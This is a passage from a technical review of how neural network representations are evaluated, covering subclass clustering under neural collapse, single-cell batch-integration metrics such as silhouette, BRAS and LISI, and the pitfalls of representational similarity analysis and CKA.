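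DenseNet-121 gave results similar to ResNet-18's, but VGG-18 did not. In VGG-18's distance matrices, cats were about as close to ships as to other cats, even early in training. Yang and colleagues could not explain the difference. How well the subclasses were preserved also depended on the learning rate and the strength of weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training.

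They did prove that subclasses can survive in a simple case, a network with one hidden layer trained on four well-separated clusters of points that shared two labels. Under certain conditions on the data and the starting weights, the hidden layer keeps clusters with the same label apart, because its units come to respond more strongly to the average of each cluster than to the noise in individual points.

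### Searching for hidden groups

If a merged class of cats and ships can shrink almost to a point and still contain two groups, so can a class of waterbirds photographed on water and on land. A low NC1 is therefore poor evidence that a network has discarded information about a spurious feature such as the background.

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) had already used such divisions to find groups that a classifier often misclassifies. Their method, GEORGE, needs class labels but no labels for the spurious feature. It trains a network normally, reduces the last-layer representations with UMAP (a method similar to t-SNE) and clusters each class separately. It then trains a second network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

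The method relies on the fact that a network's prediction depends only on the representation. If two groups had the same distribution of representations, the network would do equally well on both, so a group with much lower accuracy must be at least partly separable from the rest of its class. In Coarse CIFAR-10, however, Yang and colleagues found that the subclasses were separated even without a gap in accuracy, so a cluster alone doesn't prove that the network relies on the feature that defines it.

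For each hidden group, Sohoni and colleagues looked for the cluster that matched it best. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the group, and recall is the share of the group that falls in the cluster.

| Dataset | Hidden group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
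| CelebA | Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| CelebA, using BiT | Blond men | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The clusters contained most of the rare groups but also many other images. About four in five images in the best cluster for waterbirds on land were from other groups. Training on the clusters still raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. The CelebA result was far below the 89.3% that group DRO achieved with the true groups. Clustering representations from BiT, a large pretrained network, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 87.3%, but the original GEORGE did better on the other datasets.

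Clusters can also help detect low accuracy on some groups without group labels. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network's average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst cluster was 76.8%. Its true worst-group accuracy was even lower, at 63.3%, so the clusters understated the problem.

In photographs of skin lesions, clustering revealed a group that the researchers had not specified. The network's task was to distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones, and about half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch. Its representations separated benign images with a patch from those without. In 70% of runs, the images without a patch split again, and one of the resulting clusters consisted mostly of lesions that doctors had been able to diagnose only with a biopsy. The network's overall AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one,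 was 0.957. It was 0.922 when the researchers left out the images with patches, and 0.875 for the lesions that had needed a biopsy.

Clusters that match the classes closely can also be misleading. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, trained a small network to distinguish cats from dogs, after adding a red patch to most cat images and a blue patch to most dog images. They clustered the activations at four layers and grouped the images that fell in the same sequence of clusters. One large group was 99% dogs and another was 99% cats, but nearly all the images in the first had blue patches and nearly all those in the second had red ones. Randomising the patch colours reduced the network's accuracy from 96.5% to 54%.

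### Comparing clustering with probes across layers

A common way to score clusters against known labels is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, used it to compare clustering with supervised probes. The index considers every pair of images and counts the pairs on which the clusters and the labels agree, either because both put the two images together or because both keep them apart. If A is the number of agreements, E the number expected by chance and N the number of pairs, then

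ARI = (A − E) / (N − E).

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random clusters. Suppose four cats and four ships are split into two clusters, each with three images of one kind and one of the other. The clusters and labels agree on whether two images belong together for 16 of the 28 pairs, but chance would give about 14.3 agreements. The ARI is therefore only 0.125, although matching each cluster to its main class would classify 75% of the images correctly.

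Doimo applied the index to a ResNet152, using 90,000 ImageNet images from 300 classes. His clustering method identifies dense regions of points separated by sparser ones. It works in the full representation and does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance. He compared the clusters with the 300 classes and with a broader division into animals and objects.

For the 300 classes, the ARI stayed near zero until layer 142 of 153, then rose sharply to 0.55. Linear probe accuracy on the same classes increased almost steadily from layer to layer. A probe is trained with labels, so it can draw a boundary through an evenly filled region, whereas the clustering method can separate two classes only if there is a sparser region between them.

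For animals and objects, the ARI rose to 0.22 by layer 142 and then fell back to zero. It fell because the two large clusters split into many small ones, and dividing a category lowers the ARI even if each cluster contains only animals or only objects. The two categories were still distinguishable, since probe accuracy levelled off around layer 124 and stayed high. The ARI was also near zero at every layer of iGPT, an image generator trained without labels. But at one middle layer, about 35% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its class, compared with well under 1% by chance.

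A low ARI is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent. A probe is the better test when researchers know which feature to look for. Clustering is more useful when they don't know, as with the lesions that needed a biopsy.

### What NC1 depends on

*Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that NC1 also depends heavily on how a network is trained. It reports about 3,900 training runs with different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, and focuses on how each one applies weight decay. SGD and Adam include weight decay in the training gradient, while their variants SGDW and AdamW apply it to the weights separately. The table gives NC1 at the end of training, first for a ResNet9 trained on images of clothing and then for each optimiser's run with the best alignment between the final layer and the class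 means.

| Optimiser | NC1, ResNet9 on clothing | NC1, best-aligned run |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| SGDW | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.01 |

In the first column, the value for AdamW is five times the value for Adam, although both networks made almost no training errors. With other settings, AdamW reached 0.01, but the final layer still did not align well with the class means, so the four parts of neural collapse need not appear together. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a value below which a network counts as collapsed, and instead compare NC1 with its value before training. When they moved gradually from AdamW to Adam, most measures of collapse improved, but accuracy on validation images hardly changed.

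Architecture also affects collapse. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) varied depth, width, activation function and weight decay, and describes an intermediate "Goldilocks" range of weight decay for collapse. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a formula for networks with no non-linear steps, in which NC1 shrinks geometrically from layer to layer and the total reduction depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width.

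In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) found that another measure of variation within classes can rise while NC1 falls. They trained simple networks with six hidden layers on four image datasets. For each class, they calculated the correlations between units in a layer and kept the strongest ones needed to link all the units. They compared these correlations between two random halves of the class. On CIFAR-10, NC1 in the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 to 0.034, while the difference between the halves grew to about 60 times its initial value.

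Correlations ignore the size of the variation, so they need not shrink as a class collapses. Part of the increase may come from units that stop responding to some classes altogether, but on three of the datasets it was still large after the researchers excluded most of those units. A growing difference between random halves could also mean that the remaining variation had become less regular, so the result does not imply that the classes contained meaningful subgroups.

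## Single-cell atlases: separating cell types and mixing batches

The spurious feature in Waterbirds has only two values, land and water, but in single-cell biology it can have dozens. The larger number exposes a weakness in silhouette scores that cannot be seen with only two backgrounds.

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in an individual cell, producing tens of thousands of numbers per cell. A neural network or a simpler method compresses these numbers into a representation. Biologists call the representations of a whole dataset an embedding. They use embeddings to build atlases, which combine cells from many donors and laboratories into one map of an organ's cell types.

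In single-cell atlases, the class is the cell type, such as T cell or macrophage, and the spurious feature is the batch, a group of cells that a laboratory processed together. Equipment and procedures differ between batches and affect the measurements, so two T cells from different laboratories can look less alike than they should. *Toward informed batch correction for single-cell transcriptome integration* (Li, Lücken and colleagues, 2026) defines batch effects as variation that is irrelevant to the biological question and differs systematically between batches. What counts as a batch effect therefore depends on the question. For example, differences between donors are a batch effect in a search for cell types that everyone shares, but not in a study of how people vary.

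Integration methods try to remove batch effects from the representation. Some train the network against an adversary that predicts the batch, as Ganin and colleagues did for domains. Others give the network the batch label directly, so the representation doesn't have to encode as much batch information. Both approaches can remove too little or too much. Li and colleagues report that after fourteen datasets were integrated into the Human Lung Cell Atlas, some immune cells that earlier studies had identified, including megakaryocytes and regulatory T cells, could not be distinguished from others.

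A good embedding should separate cell types and mix the batches within each type. Many researchers have used the silhouette score to measure both.

### Turning the silhouette into a benchmark score

Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, argue that using the silhouette to benchmark single-cell integration breaks the assumptions behind the score. Rousseeuw designed the silhouette for clusters found by an algorithm, and it is commonly used to choose how many clusters to look for in a single embedding. For example, Rautenstrauch and Ohler generated points in three clusters and ran k-means with two, three and four clusters. The average silhouette was highest, at 0.78, for three.

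Benchmarks of integration methods computed silhouettes using known labels instead of the algorithm's clusters, and compared them across different embeddings instead of across clusterings of a single embedding.

For cell types, researchers usually rescale the average silhouette width (ASW) to run from 0 to 1:

cell type ASW = (average silhouette by cell type + 1) / 2.

A score of 0.5 means that the cell types overlap.

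Batches should overlap, so researchers invert the silhouette score when measuring batch mixing. The older version treats each batch as one cluster and calculates 1 − |average silhouette by batch|, sometimes without the absolute value. This can greatly overstate mixing when a batch contains several cell types. Suppose two cell types are 10 apart and two batches are 1 apart at right angles to that, with no noise. The average distance from a cell to its own batch is 5, because half of the batch is the other cell type. The average distance to the other batch is about 5.52. The silhouette is therefore only 0.095 and the mixing score is about 0.90, although the batches do not overlap at all.

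*Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* (2022), a large comparison known as scIB, introduced a version that handles each cell type separately. For each type, it averages

1 − |s(i)|

over the cells, where s(i) is the silhouette of cell i by batch among cells of its own type. It then averages the results over all types. In the example above, each cell is at distance 0 from its own batch and 1 from the other, so this version correctly gives 0. Rautenstrauch and Ohler call it batch ASW and advise against using the older version at all.

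Silhouettes are widely used to score the removal of batch effects. Rautenstrauch and Ohler searched the Nature Portfolio journals up to April 2025 and found 66 papers that had used one for this purpose. Some of these studied images of cells or the positions of cells in tissue rather than sequencing data alone.

### The nearest-cluster problem

Even when computed separately for each cell type, the silhouette has a more basic flaw as a measure of batch mixing, because it compares a cell's own cluster with only the nearest other cluster. This works for measuring separation, since a cluster that is far from its nearest neighbour is far from every other cluster too. But a batch can overlap its nearest neighbour and still be far from the others, so the silhouette can miss poor mixing.

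Suppose two laboratories each study T cells from two donors, giving four batches of equal size, and a model represents each cell as a single number. In the first laboratory's batches, A and B, half of the cells have the value 0 and half have the value 1. In the second laboratory's batches, C and D, the values are 10 and 11. A cell in batch A is on average 0.5 from the cells in its own batch, 0.5 from those in batch B and about 10 from those in C and D. The nearest other batch is B, so the silhouette is (0.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0 and batch ASW is 1, the highest possible score. The score would still be 1 if the two laboratories' values were 1,000 apart.

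With three or more batches, batch ASW can miss differences between batches because it compares each cell's own batch only with the nearest other batch. This is likely when batches form groups, such as several similar samples from each laboratory. Rautenstrauch and Ohler simulated four samples in two such groups. Batch ASW was 0.98 with no difference between the groups, 0.96 with a mild difference and 0.98 with a strong one.

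Rautenstrauch and Ohler suggest in *Metrics Matter*, an earlier version of the paper, that the flaw went unnoticed because researchers first tried these scores on small datasets without groups of similar batches.

### The preference for round, compact clusters

Cell type ASW has a different weakness, because the silhouette score is higher for clusters that are compact, round and far apart, and cell types need not be compact or round. A type may form a long curve, for instance, because its cells are at different stages of development.

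The score therefore depends on how an embedding arranges its cells as well as on whether it separates the cell types. In one simulation by Rautenstrauch and Ohler, two cell types were clearly separate in three embeddings that differed only in the shape of the clusters and the distance between them. Cell type ASW ranged from 0.77 to 0.93, although the three embeddings were equally valid biologically. In the earlier worked example, the silhouette by class also depended on the size of the background signal.

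Very different embeddings can also receive the same score. Cell type ASW was 0.65 for a pair of similar cell types, a pair distorted by strong batch effects, and a third, deliberately extreme arrangement. External labels can define clusters with irregular shapes like these, but an algorithm such as k-means rarely would, because it would divide the points differently.

*On metrics for subpopulation detection in single-cell and spatial omics data* (2025) raises a related objection. Biologists often cluster cells by linking each one to its nearest neighbours, which requires only that the embedding preserve short distances. A silhouette also depends on long distances, so a lower silhouette does not necessarily mean worse clustering.

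### Bone marrow, lung and breast

Rautenstrauch and Ohler also tested the scores on real cells. They first noticed the nearest-cluster problem in bone marrow data from a competition at NeurIPS 2021, a machine learning conference. The organisers designed the dataset so that samples differed more between sites than between donors at the same site.

For their main test, Rautenstrauch and Ohler took four samples from two sites and made four embeddings:

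1. An unintegrated embedding used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
2. A naive integration first selected genes that varied within several batches, then applied PCA.
3. An effective integration used liam, a neural network that the two researchers had developed.
4. An optimised integration used liam with a stronger adversarial penalty on batch information.

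Batch ASW should have risen from the first embedding to the last, but it ranked them incorrectly and even gave higher scores to embeddings with stronger batch effects. The same happened on the full dataset of 69,249 cells.

For the lung and breast atlases, the evaluation compared unintegrated and naive embeddings with the integrated ones published by the atlases' creators. The table summarises the results.

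| Dataset | Cells | Batch ASW | Cell type ASW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow, four samples | 24,704 | Wrong order | Almost the same for unintegrated and naive |
| Lung atlas | 584,944 | Right order, small differences | Similar for naive and published |
| Breast atlas | 51,367 | Reversed order | Right order |

In the breast atlas, the worst integration had the best batch ASW. Cell type ASW ranked the embeddings correctly there, probably because the cell types were already well separated and the batch effects were limited. Each silhouette score thus ranked the embeddings correctly in one of the three datasets, but not the same one.

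Nobody knows the true representation of a bone marrow cell, so Rautenstrauch and Ohler based the "right order" on the assumptions that stronger integration methods should produce better embeddings and that differences between healthy donors are noise. Batch ASW also failed in their simulations, where they set the size of the batch effect themselves and so did not need these assumptions.

### Counting the batches among a cell's neighbours

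Other measures look at a cell's nearest neighbours instead of average distances. The local inverse Simpson's index (LISI) estimates how many batches are effectively present among them. In its simplest form, it is

LISI = 1 / Σ p_b²,

where p_b is the share of the neighbours that come from batch b. If all the neighbours come from one batch, LISI is 1. If they come equally from four batches, it is 4. With 90% from one batch and 10% from another, it is only 1.22, since the second batch is barely present. Researchers often rescale it with (LISI − 1) / (B − 1), where B is the number of batches, so that 0 means no mixing and 1 means perfect mixing, as *PAIR* (2026) does. When applied to batches the measure is known as iLISI, and when applied to cell types as cLISI.

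In the example with two laboratories, a cell in batch A has neighbours only from A and B. LISI is 2 out of a possible 4, or 0.33 after rescaling, so it detects the separation that batch ASW misses.

The silhouette itself can also be fixed. Rautenstrauch and Ohler propose the batch-removal-adapted silhouette (BRAS), which keeps the batch ASW formula but replaces the distance to the nearest other batch with the mean distance to cells in all the other batches. By default, BRAS also uses cosine distance, which distinguished good from bad embeddings more clearly in their tests.

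The next table shows the three measures for the four batches, with C and D at various distances from A and B. For simplicity, BRAS uses ordinary distance here.

| Distance between laboratories | Batch ASW | BRAS | Rescaled LISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

BRAS keeps falling as the cells from the two laboratories move apart, but LISI stops falling once the groups no longer overlap, because each cell's neighbours then stay the same. The choice between them depends on whether the size of the remaining batch effect matters or only its presence. BRAS is also less sensitive to the exact proportions of batches in each neighbourhood. Rautenstrauch and Ohler attribute a marked disagreement between the two kinds of measure on the lung atlas to this difference.

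### Why mixing alone is not enough

LISI has its own flaw when batches contain different cell types. Andreatta, Hérault and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised integration of single-cell transcriptomics data*, simulated three batches. Batch 1 contained two cell types in equal parts, batch 2 only the second type and batch 3 only the first. With no batch effect and well-separated cell types, iLISI was about 1.75. When the researchers also removed the differences between the cell types, iLISI rose to about 2.75, a better score for an embedding that had lost all the biology.

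If the batches are equally large, a third of the cells of the first type come from batch 1 and two thirds from batch 3. Even with perfect mixing, LISI among these cells is 1 / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1.8. Merging the cell types puts cells from all three batches in every neighbourhood, which raises LISI towards 3.

Andreatta and colleagues therefore propose CiLISI, which calculates LISI separately for each cell type and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. In their simulation, CiLISI was similar for the two embeddings without batch effects, although the cell types were distinguishable in only one of them. Losing the distinction between cell types no longer raises the score, but it doesn't lower it either.

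Batch-mixing scores alone cannot show whether a representation preserves cell type. Suppose a network ignores its input and gives each cell a random vector. Batch ASW, BRAS and CiLISI are then all near their maximum because the vectors contain no information about batch, but the vectors contain no information about cell type either. Removing a spurious feature is useful only if the representation keeps the class information, so a benchmark has to measure both the removal and what is kept.

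Andreatta and colleagues recommend combining CiLISI with cell type ASW or cLISI. Rautenstrauch and Ohler prefer to combine it with the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between cell types and clusters found by an algorithm, because cell type ASW is unreliable and cLISI hardly distinguished their embeddings. When they simulated excessive correction, mixing was high, but the low ARI revealed the problem. CiLISI, BRAS and the ARI each ranked the embeddings correctly in all their datasets.

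The ARI depends on the clustering, however. Rautenstrauch and Ohler ran a clustering algorithm at many levels of detail and kept the highest ARI, as scIB does. For the naive integration of the full bone marrow data, the clustering with the highest ARI had 12 clusters, although the data had 22 cell types. In several cases, the ranking of the embeddings changed when they allowed only clusterings whose number of clusters was within 20% of the true number of cell types.

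The conflict between mixing and separation is greatest when batches differ in their cell types. Batch and cell type are then correlated, so removing one can erase part of the other, as with LEACE. Andreatta and colleagues showed this by altering the proportions of cell types in a pancreas dataset. Seurat CCA, a popular method, performed best when the proportions were balanced, but its performance dropped sharply when they were not. Methods that used known cell type labels during integration handled the imbalance better.

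### Combining the two scores

Many benchmarks combine separation and mixing into one number, which can hide a failure in either. The scIB benchmark weights the preservation of biology at 0.6 and mixing at 0.4. If these weights were applied to only cell type ASW and one mixing score, random vectors would score 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. An embedding with a cell type ASW of 0.65 and a mixing score of 0.75 would score 0.69, slightly less than the random vectors. The full benchmark is less vulnerable to this problem because it includes measures such as the ARI, which is near zero for random vectors.

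A harmonic mean is stricter than an ordinary mean because it is high only if both scores are high. For scores of 1 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.55 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2020) used a harmonic mean to combine its cell-type and batch silhouette scores.

Even so, an average over the dataset does not show whether the same cells are both well separated and well mixed. Díaz-Mejía, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Optimizing Organism Wide Single-Cell RNA Alignment Methods*, propose a score called KNI that requires both for each cell. A cell fails if too many of its nearest neighbours come from its own batch. Otherwise, its predicted type is the most common type among its neighbours from other batches. KNI is the share of all cells with a correct prediction.

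Suppose half of the cells are near others of their type but only within their own batch, while the other half are well mixed but near the wrong types. Separate scores for type and mixing would both be 50%, as would their average, but KNI would be 0. If instead half of the cells passed both tests and the rest passed neither, the separate scores would be the same but KNI would be 50%. This difference matters in practice because Díaz-Mejía and colleagues found that a model's mixing score was only weakly related to its accuracy in predicting cell types. KNI also resembles a test of transfer, because it predicts the type of a cell in one batch from labelled cells in others.

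High scores for both cell type separation and batch mixing can be misleading. Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025), in *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, trained a simple three-layer network called Islander that outscored the leading methods on a varied set of atlases but distorted the biological structure of the data. Díaz-Mejía and colleagues explain that a network trained on cell type labels can gather each type into an isolated island. Such an embedding does well on scores that measure only whether cells with the same label are together and batches are mixed, but it may lose the relationships between types, such as which types develop from which. These scores also cannot detect the loss of subtypes that the labels do not distinguish, which is a serious gap if an atlas is meant to help discover new subtypes.

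### What benchmarks used in 2026

The widely used scoring package scib-metrics added BRAS in June 2025 and made it the default a month later, replacing the old batch silhouette, according to the package's *Changelog*. Overall scores from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable, even if both are labeled scIB.

In July 2026 the package added another measure of mixing, sBEE. *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE* (2026) introduced it after finding conditions under which each of the existing measures fails. According to scib-metrics' *scib_metrics.sbee*, it is the harmonic mean of two scores. The first measures whether a cell is closer to cells of its type in its own batch than to those in other batches. The second compares the mix of batches around the cell with the overall mix for its type. In the example with two laboratories,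 each neighbourhood contains two batches in equal parts when it should contain four, so the second score would be low. Like CiLISI, sBEE measures only mixing and needs to be paired with a measure of separation.

Some researchers still used the older scores. *Cross-dataset annotation harmonization for cell-type hierarchy construction*, published in July 2026, and *COBRA*, published in September, both describe silhouettes that compare each cell with the nearest other batch. The nearest-cluster problem can affect their results whenever some batches are more similar to each other than to the rest.

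Researchers also continued to use the scIB benchmark to evaluate new neural networks. In October, Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026) used its measures in *VampPrior Unleashed* to evaluate a change to scVI on six atlases. In November, Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026) reported overall scIB scores in *OCCAM* for their own network and many others, including an untrained baseline.

| Method | Pancreas | Blood | Overall |
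|---|---|---|---|
| OCCAM | 53.10 | 54.33 | 53.72 |
| PCA | 47.48 | 54.56 | 51.02 |
| Untrained network | 43.59 | 47.71 | 45.65 |
| scGPT, retrained | 37.39 | 53.66 | 45.53 |

The best network scored only about eight points higher than the untrained one, so much of the score evidently requires no training, as with the Trifeature probes. A retrained scGPT, a much larger model than PCA, scored slightly lower overall than the untrained network.

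## Comparing networks that rely on different features by RSA

Silhouette scores and LISI evaluate one representation at a time and need labels. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can compare two networks directly, without labels, using their dissimilarity matrices. In practice, these matrices can be very similar even when the networks use different features, for example if one recognises waterbirds by their appearance and the other by the water behind them. The matrices can also differ when the networks encode the same information.

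### RSA and centred kernel alignment

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced RSA in 2008 to connect brain recordings, behaviour and computer models. In the same year, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used it to compare how humans and monkeys respond to 92 images in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The dissimilarity matrices of the two species matched closely. In both species, responses differed more between animate and inanimate objects than between narrower categories such as human faces and human bodies.

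*Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a linear probe reveals one projection of a representation, while the full dissimilarity matrix captures what any linear projection could reveal, if noise is equally strong in every direction. RSA loses much of this detail when it reduces two matrices to one correlation.

Machine learning researchers often use a close relative of RSA called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. In its linear form, it compares dot products instead of distances. For each network, the researcher subtracts the mean representation, then calculates the dot product between the representations of every pair of inputs. If K_ij is the result for inputs i and j in one network and L_ij is the result in the other, then

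CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²),

where each sum runs over all pairs. CKA is 1 if one representation is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

Large signals dominate this score. Suppose a network encodes two uncorrelated features with variances v₁ and v₂, and each feature has two equally common values. Its CKA with a network that encodes only the first feature is

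v₁ / √(v₁² + v₂²).

In the earlier example (y, 3s), the bird component y has a variance of 1 and the background component 3s has a variance of 9. The CKA between this representation and a network that encodes only the background is therefore 0.99, while the CKA with a network that encodes only the bird is 0.11, although a probe can decode the bird and the background perfectly from (y, 3s).

### Networks trained on shape, texture or colour

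RSA can distinguish networks that use different features when the features vary independently in the test images. In the Trifeature experiments described earlier, networks trained to classify the same feature had much more similar matrices than networks trained to classify different features. The choice of feature affected this similarity far more than the architecture or the layer did.

The size of the score is harder to interpret. The average RSA correlation was 0.62 between two networks trained on shape but 0.41 between two trained on texture. Two untrained networks also scored 0.62. A researcher who knew only these numbers might conclude that the texture networks relied on different features from each other. Networks trained on one feature also resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on another feature.

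### One network that computes two features

In those experiments, networks that classified strings of binary digits showed a more serious problem, because an easy feature dominated the comparisons even when a network had also learned a hard one. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied this effect in detail in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a network with separate outputs for two features of each string. The easy feature was the value of a single digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd.

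The two features were independent, and the network computed both perfectly on new strings. Both outputs came from the same last hidden layer, by a linear calculation, so a linear probe could also decode both features from that layer. To measure how strongly the layer represented each feature, the researchers used linear regression to predict the representation from the feature. This is the reverse of probing. The share of variance that a feature explains is

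R² = 1 − (mean squared prediction error / total variance of the representation).

In the example (y, 3s), the bird explains 10% of the variance and the background explains 90%.

*Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a review of these experiments for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the trained network's last hidden layer and the hard feature only about 5%. If the remaining variance were spread thinly over many directions, the formula above would give the trained network a CKA of about 0.995 with a network that encoded only the easy feature and about 0.10 with one that encoded only the hard feature.

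RSA produced the same pattern in real networks. The network that computed both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features sometimes resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features of the same digits. The networks with the most similar matrices therefore did not always compute the most similar functions.

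The hard feature, though weakly represented, still controlled half of the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues used the regression to predict the representation with a feature present and with it absent, then took the difference. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference reversed the network's output for that feature on every test string. The output for the other feature stayed the same unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change because the representations of its two values were closer together.

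Simplifying the representation can remove such a feature. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four directions.

### Why the easy feature dominates

One cause is the order in which the network learned the features. It learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

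The other cause is that a network can encode a non-linear feature in several ways. XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1, is a simple example. One network might have a unit for "at least one digit is 1" (OR) and another for "both digits are 1" (AND). A second network might have one unit for "only the first digit is 1" and one for "only the second digit is 1".

| Digits | OR | AND | Only first | Only second |
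|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks can compute XOR with a linear output layer, the first by subtracting AND from OR and the second by adding its two units. But the first gives the same representation to (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the second gives the same representation to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The distances between the four inputs' representations have a correlation of −0.79 across the two networks, so RSA would rate them as very dissimilar even though they compute the same function.

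A large network may contain parts of several such solutions, which spreads the variance over many directions. To account for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance all 16 patterns of the four relevant digits jointly explained. The easy feature still dominated when the network had learned both features at once. But the gap disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more.

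In networks trained to classify the colour, texture and shape of objects, colour was the easiest feature to learn, but it did not always explain the most variance. It did in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape explained the most in ResNets, which have connections that skip layers. The variance explained also depended on how often a feature appeared in the training data, and on the choice of optimiser when combined with dropout, which switches off random units during training. It is therefore safer to measure how much variance each feature explains than to infer it from the feature's difficulty.

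These findings also complicate comparisons between networks and brains. Neuroscientists often use the similarity between individuals as a noise ceiling, the highest score they expect a model to reach. An earlier version of the review, *Representation biases* (2025), points out that two individuals may compute the same hard feature but encode it in incompatible ways. Part of the computation then counts as noise, and a model could reach the ceiling without computing the hard feature.

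### A pixel that imitates a network

RSA can also give a high score to two networks that use entirely different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, demonstrated this by adding a single telltale pixel to images. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train an image network, VGG-16, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and calculate the typical distance between its representations of each pair of classes.
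2. Choose a pixel location for each class so that the distances between locations match the distances between classes. The researchers searched until the two sets of distances had a correlation above 0.9.
3. Add the pixel to every image and train a second network on the altered images.
4. Compare the two networks by RSA, using images with and without the pixel.

The second network classified images with the pixel perfectly but performed near chance on images without it. The first network performed equally well on both, so it ignored the pixel. Yet on images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The researchers had placed the pixels close together for classes that the first network represented similarly, and the second network gave similar representations to classes whose pixels were close together.

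The score was much lower when pixel locations were unrelated or negatively related to the first network's distances. It was also low on test images without the pixel, wherever the pixel had been placed during training. The score therefore depended on the test images as well as the networks.

Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. They used 3,200 images in eight categories and replaced the pixel with a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkey data as well as a network trained on ordinary images did. The main comparison used only 28 distances, one for each pair of categories.

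In both experiments, the researchers had copied the distances from the system they wanted to imitate. Ordinary images would be unlikely to match those distances by chance. In their last experiment, the researchers instead placed the pixels by hand, using six categories that included human faces, animal bodies and natural objects. They put pixels for animate categories closer to each other than to those for inanimate ones, and pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks trained on these pixels matched human brain recordings as well as a normally trained network did, while networks trained on randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower.

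Many real features could follow the same hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so networks that each used only one of these features might have similar matrices. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether such features explain published similarities between networks and brains. They recommend comparing systems on more varied datasets and running controlled experiments that separate these features. They also consider RSA well suited to comparing a system with explicit hypothesis matrices. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), a later workshop paper, also calls for studies that manipulate images in theoretically motivated ways.

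### The same information with a different matrix

The opposite error is also possible, because two networks can encode the same information equally well and still have different matrices (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026, *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*).

Their simplest example has four units that respond to a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each unit's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. If four stimuli, also 90 degrees apart, coincide with the preferred directions, each stimulus activates one unit, and every pair is √2 apart in the representation. If we rotate all the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two units equally. Neighbouring stimuli now share a unit and are only 1 apart, while opposite stimuli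 are still √2 apart.

In both versions, subtracting the responses of opposite units gives the coordinates needed to recover the direction exactly, so neither has lost any information. But CKA between the two versions is only 0.82 on these four stimuli. Rotating the whole representation doesn't change CKA, but rotating the preferred directions isn't equivalent to rotating the whole representation.

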